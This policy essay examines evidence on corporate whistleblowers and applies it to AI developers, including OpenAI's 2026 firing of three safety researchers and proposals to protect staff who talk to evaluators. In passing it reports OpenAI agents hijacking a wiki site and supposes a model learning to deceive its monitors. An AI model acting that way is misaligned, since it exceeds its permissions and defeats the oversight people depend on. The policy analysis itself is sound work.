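The best-known study covers frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, which the *Journal of Finance* published the following year, started with 2,171 securities class actions. Law firms file these suits almost automatically when a share price drops, so few big frauds would be missing from the list. The researchers removed smaller and foreign companies, dismissed suits and settlements below $3 million, which left 216 cases. They read about 800 news articles on each case to work out who first brought the fraud to light, and a year later they coded every case again without looking at their earlier answers. (Nearly all the companies settled without admitting anything, so strictly speaking these are alleged frauds.)

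Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each. Dyck and colleagues think employees do well because they learn about a fraud through their normal work, while outsiders have to look for it. Access to inside information raised the chance of detecting a fraud by 15 percentage points, though the effect disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to the most expensive frauds.

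The 17% may be too low, because the researchers would have credited a journalist even if an employee had secretly tipped the journalist off. They also credited only whoever set off the revelations. For Enron, that was the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the executive usually called the whistleblower. Even so, most large frauds came to light without an employee exposing them first, which is a good reason not to rely on whistleblowers alone.

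### Protection, payment and anonymity

Whistleblower laws often combine a ban on retaliation with rewards or anonymous channels, which makes it hard to tell which of them works.

The evidence for legal protection alone is weak. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned retaliation against employees of listed companies who report fraud, and Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the ban had any effect. Over the same period, the share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24% after a new standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud.

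This was a weak test, because the data ended about two years after the law passed and employees exposed at most 37 of the 216 frauds. The researchers also measured each group's share of the frauds exposed, so a jump in the auditors' share would hide a small rise in the number of employees who came forward. But employees had reason to doubt that the law would help them. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they were fired, quit under duress or were given significantly different duties. Many said they would not come forward again.

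A 2021 study of workplace safety by the accounting researchers Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos is more encouraging. It found that employees made more safety complaints to the federal regulator when American states raised unemployment benefits, which makes losing a job less costly. The result suggests that fear of lost income keeps some people quiet about physical dangers as well as fraud, although higher benefits are not a whistleblower law. Unemployment benefits would mean little to an AI researcher with millions of dollars in shares, for whom the nearest equivalent would be a rule that stops companies from taking back equity.

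The evidence that payment works is better. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. These rewards are most often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. The gap remained after they controlled for differences between industries, although healthcare fraud might still be easier for employees to spot in ways the researchers could not measure. Successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million on average.

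Employees withheld their names in 45% of the cases they exposed. Some AI employees also want anonymity, even when they are only expressing an opinion. By late July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier developers had signed Pacing the Frontier, a public statement, 267 of them anonymously, even though Anthropic's chief executive also signed. These figures don't show how many people would have stayed silent if they had been forced to give their names.

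Anonymity also makes a report harder to use. An investigator can't judge how much an unknown source could have seen, and can't ask for missing documents unless the channel allows replies. At a frontier developer, perhaps five people know about a particular test, so the details needed to make a report convincing may also identify its author.

### Whether the reports are any good

Whistleblowers appear to help prosecutors. Andrew Call and three other accounting researchers (2018) matched government records of whistleblowers' allegations to American enforcement actions for false financial reporting between 1978 and 2012. When a whistleblower was involved, companies paid about $93 million more in penalties on average, and executives' prison sentences were about 27 months longer. Regulators also began proceedings sooner. Whistleblowers may be more likely to come forward about the worst frauds,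 which would explain part of the difference, so these figures don't isolate the effect of a whistleblower's involvement.

Two studies found evidence against employers' common worry that rewards for whistleblowers attract weak or invented claims. In a 2007 version of their paper, Dyck and colleagues reported that rewards for exposing fraud against the government helped to detect it without increasing frivolous suits. Aiyesha Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied court rulings that raised the reward a whistleblower could expect under the False Claims Act. After these rulings, people filed more lawsuits, the Justice Department spent longer investigating them, and a larger share ended in settlement. If the extra suits had been mostly opportunistic, the share that settled should have fallen.

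A reward programme still has to sort through many reports. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. In the 2024 financial year it received almost 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and paid $255 million to 47 whistleblowers. Excluding the tips from those two people, it received over 200 for each person it paid. This ratio gives an idea of the workload but is not a success rate, because awards usually follow tips from years earlier and a tip can be useful without earning an award. A state office with a handful of AI specialists could not handle that workload.

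### Why fraud is an imperfect guide to AI

Fraud is illegal, and it leaves records. An investigator who receives a tip about false invoices can compare the invoices with deliveries and bank payments. Researchers can study the quality of tips because a conviction or a large settlement usually confirms the ones that were right.

Some whistleblower reports about AI would resemble reports of fraud. Suppose an employee of Halden says that a manager replaced a bad test score with a better one before the safety committee met. The two versions of the file would prove it. The research on fraud is a fairly good guide to reports like this, and to any other claim that a company broke a written promise.

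Whistleblower reports are hard to verify when they concern predicted risks, which most worry the people who signed the 2024 open letter. Suppose an employee of an AI developer reports that its next model will probably learn to deceive its monitors, but colleagues who have seen the same results disagree. No document can settle the matter. If nothing goes wrong for two years, she may have been mistaken or the developer may have been lucky. Her report usefully tells an official that a well-informed person is worried, but the official would need an expert assessment before acting on it.

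Rewards are also harder to arrange for AI. They usually come out of the money the government recovers, so there is nothing to share when a danger breaks no law. Even when a company breaks the law, SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A 30% share would be $300,000, far less than the nearly $2 million that Daniel Kokotajlo risked by refusing OpenAI's exit agreement. To pay AI whistleblowers, lawmakers would need much larger penalties or a separate fund. Paying for predictions that nobody can check would reward exaggeration, so rewards make most sense for reports of hidden test results, false statements and broken promises.

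Stock market listings make some AI risks a matter for the SEC. Anthropic has been listed since November, and its statements to investors cover the pace of its research and the threshold in its safety framework. An employee who could show that such a statement was false might be reporting securities fraud, and could then qualify for the SEC's whistleblower protections and possibly an award.

### What AI employees have reported so far

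Almost no figures exist on how often AI employees use official channels. California's first summary of reports under SB 53 is due in January 2027. The EU's AI Office opened an online tool for anonymously reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act in November 2025, but the EU's protection against retaliation for such reports began only in August 2026. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, found in the summer of 2025 that no other leading developer had published one. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask an independent expert a question before deciding whether they have anything to report.

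Counts of reports at AI developers, once available, will be easy to misread, because a developer that receives no reports may have worse problems than one that receives 50. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied nearly two million reports to American companies' internal hotlines and found that companies with more reports faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. Employees use a channel they trust, so managers hear about problems while they are still small.

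The most useful warning known so far went to managers. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from members of Congress about it. According to the letter, which cites the *New York Times*, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face hack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time.

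In late October, OpenAI supplied some evidence that the employees had found a real weakness when it said that its new monitors, run on a replay of the hack, flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The employees' warning was useful whether or not they predicted the hack, because they had identified a missing safeguard, which an outsider could have checked. The warning failed because the only people known to have received it were under pressure to release the models. A law against retaliation can make it safer for employees to go next to someone who has no product to release, even though it can't make executives listen.

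The public learned of at least one other incident without an employee's help. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and the company reportedly knew for months before independent researchers revealed it. Some of OpenAI's staff must have known. One of them may have told the authorities in confidence, but if so, the report had no public result.

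### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the hack. Balesni had also worked on that investigation and was trying to get developers to agree to keep their models' written reasoning readable so that people could monitor it. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

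OpenAI reportedly began investigating a leak after a September news article said that Astra, its new model, used a design that improved its performance but hid more of its reasoning. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI's security team called three safety researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The team found that some of them had been writing to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, reportedly with messages set to disappear.

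OpenAI said publicly that the three researchers had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called this a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*), but did not say what information was involved. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he was told he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

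The researchers gave a fuller account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they never believed their dealings with outsiders went beyond their jobs. They write that OpenAI was still inventing its rules for the METR investigation while the investigation was under way.

| Matter | OpenAI's position | The researchers' position | What is publicly known |
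|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with outsiders | They mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures | Korbak followed the policies as they then stood; Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details | They had such contact, and for Korbak and Balesni it was part of the job; the content of the messages is not public |
| The Astra article | OpenAI reportedly treated it as a leak and investigated | They were not the source, and the article damaged their own work | Nobody has publicly identified the source |
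| An executive's email | Its statement on the dismissals mentions breaches of policy on "accessing" information, without giving details | Wang had been given access for recruiting, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes | Only Wang's side has been described in detail |
| Reason for dismissal | Breach of trust | OpenAI put its short-term interests ahead of safety | No outside body has published a finding |

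The disappearing messages look bad for the researchers, though many people who work with secrets use them routinely. Contact with Greenblatt was not surprising in itself, since he was one of the three investigators OpenAI had invited to examine the hack. But permission to discuss the hack would not have covered the design of an unreleased model. The dispute depends on what the messages said, which may be impossible to establish if they are gone. News reports differ even on the subject, with Free Press Journal mentioning model designs and Nolan citing a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned OpenAI's infrastructure.

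The three are therefore neither proven whistleblowers nor proven leakers. The effect on their former colleagues does not depend on who is right. The researchers write that if conduct considered normal a month earlier is now grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. Nobody has measured whether staff have become more cautious, but OpenAI could easily reduce the uncertainty by publishing its rules on outside contact.

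Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, took up the case on 29 October. According to Constantin, they asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and they asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They wanted answers by 13 November.

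One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to end its work with METR, but in November OpenAI announced METR as one of its four embedded assessors.

OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In April 2024 it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In January 2026 it fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that retaliation is almost impossible to prove in such a case, and that the remaining staff will notice. OpenAI would also struggle to convince outsiders that it had acted fairly, even if it had.

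### Whether employees can safely talk to an evaluator

Even if Korbak's account is correct, American whistleblower law probably did not protect him. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Nolan, said that California protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company, but not those who tell a private organisation or the press. He knew of no law that covered disclosures to outside safety groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Neither SB 53 nor Senator Grassley's bill lists private evaluators among the people an employee can safely tell.

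A difference in whistleblower protection weakens Anthropic's comparison of METR's staff to bank examiners. Federal law forbids a bank from firing an employee for giving a federal banking agency information about a possible violation, or about a substantial and specific danger to public safety. An Anthropic employee who gives METR the same kind of information has no such protection, because METR is not a government agency.

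Protection matters to evaluators because they rely on interviews to check a company's conduct. Suppose an evaluator at Halden asks an engineer whether anyone reads the monitoring system's alerts, and nobody has for a month. If the engineer thinks she could lose her job for saying so, she will say that she has to check with her manager, and the evaluator will get the manager's answer. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, make the broader complaint that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators, then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so.

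A company can reasonably reply that sharing information it has approved is different from sharing whatever an employee chooses. Evaluators work with competing developers and are targets for theft. If the law protected disclosures to any group that called itself a safety organisation, an employee could send a model's design to almost anyone and claim protection afterwards. Bullock's doubts are a convincing objection to a rule that broad.

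Objections to broad whistleblower protections are much less convincing against a narrow rule protecting employees who speak to an evaluator the company has already let in. The company's contract with the evaluator could name the evaluator's staff, list the subjects they are examining and specify a secure channel. The company would promise not to punish an employee for answering the evaluator's questions truthfully on those subjects through that channel, or for pointing out something the evaluator had missed. It could still discipline an employee who sent unrelated secrets or used a private phone. If the company dismissed someone who had spoken to the evaluator, the evaluator could say so in its report.

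Such a clause might have protected Korbak for what he told METR about the hack. It probably would not have covered disappearing messages on a personal phone. It would not have covered Balesni's negotiations with other developers or Wang's access to an executive's email either, but all three would have known in advance which conversations the clause protected.

The employee is usually not a party to such a contract and may be unable to enforce it. Legislators could fix this by extending whistleblower protection to employees who report to approved evaluators. The EU's whistleblower directive partly does this. It lets a company appoint an outside party, such as an auditor, to run its internal reporting channel, so a report to that auditor can count as a protected internal report. In financial law, Sarbanes-Oxley offers another model by forbidding a listed company's officers and directors to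 coerce or mislead the auditor of its accounts.

In the United States, the FRONTIER Act is the obvious place for such a rule. It would give licensed verifiers, whom the government would already have vetted, access to the largest developers' staff. As the bill stands, a developer would have to let its employees be interviewed, but the sponsors' summary includes no provision that would stop it from firing them for what they said.
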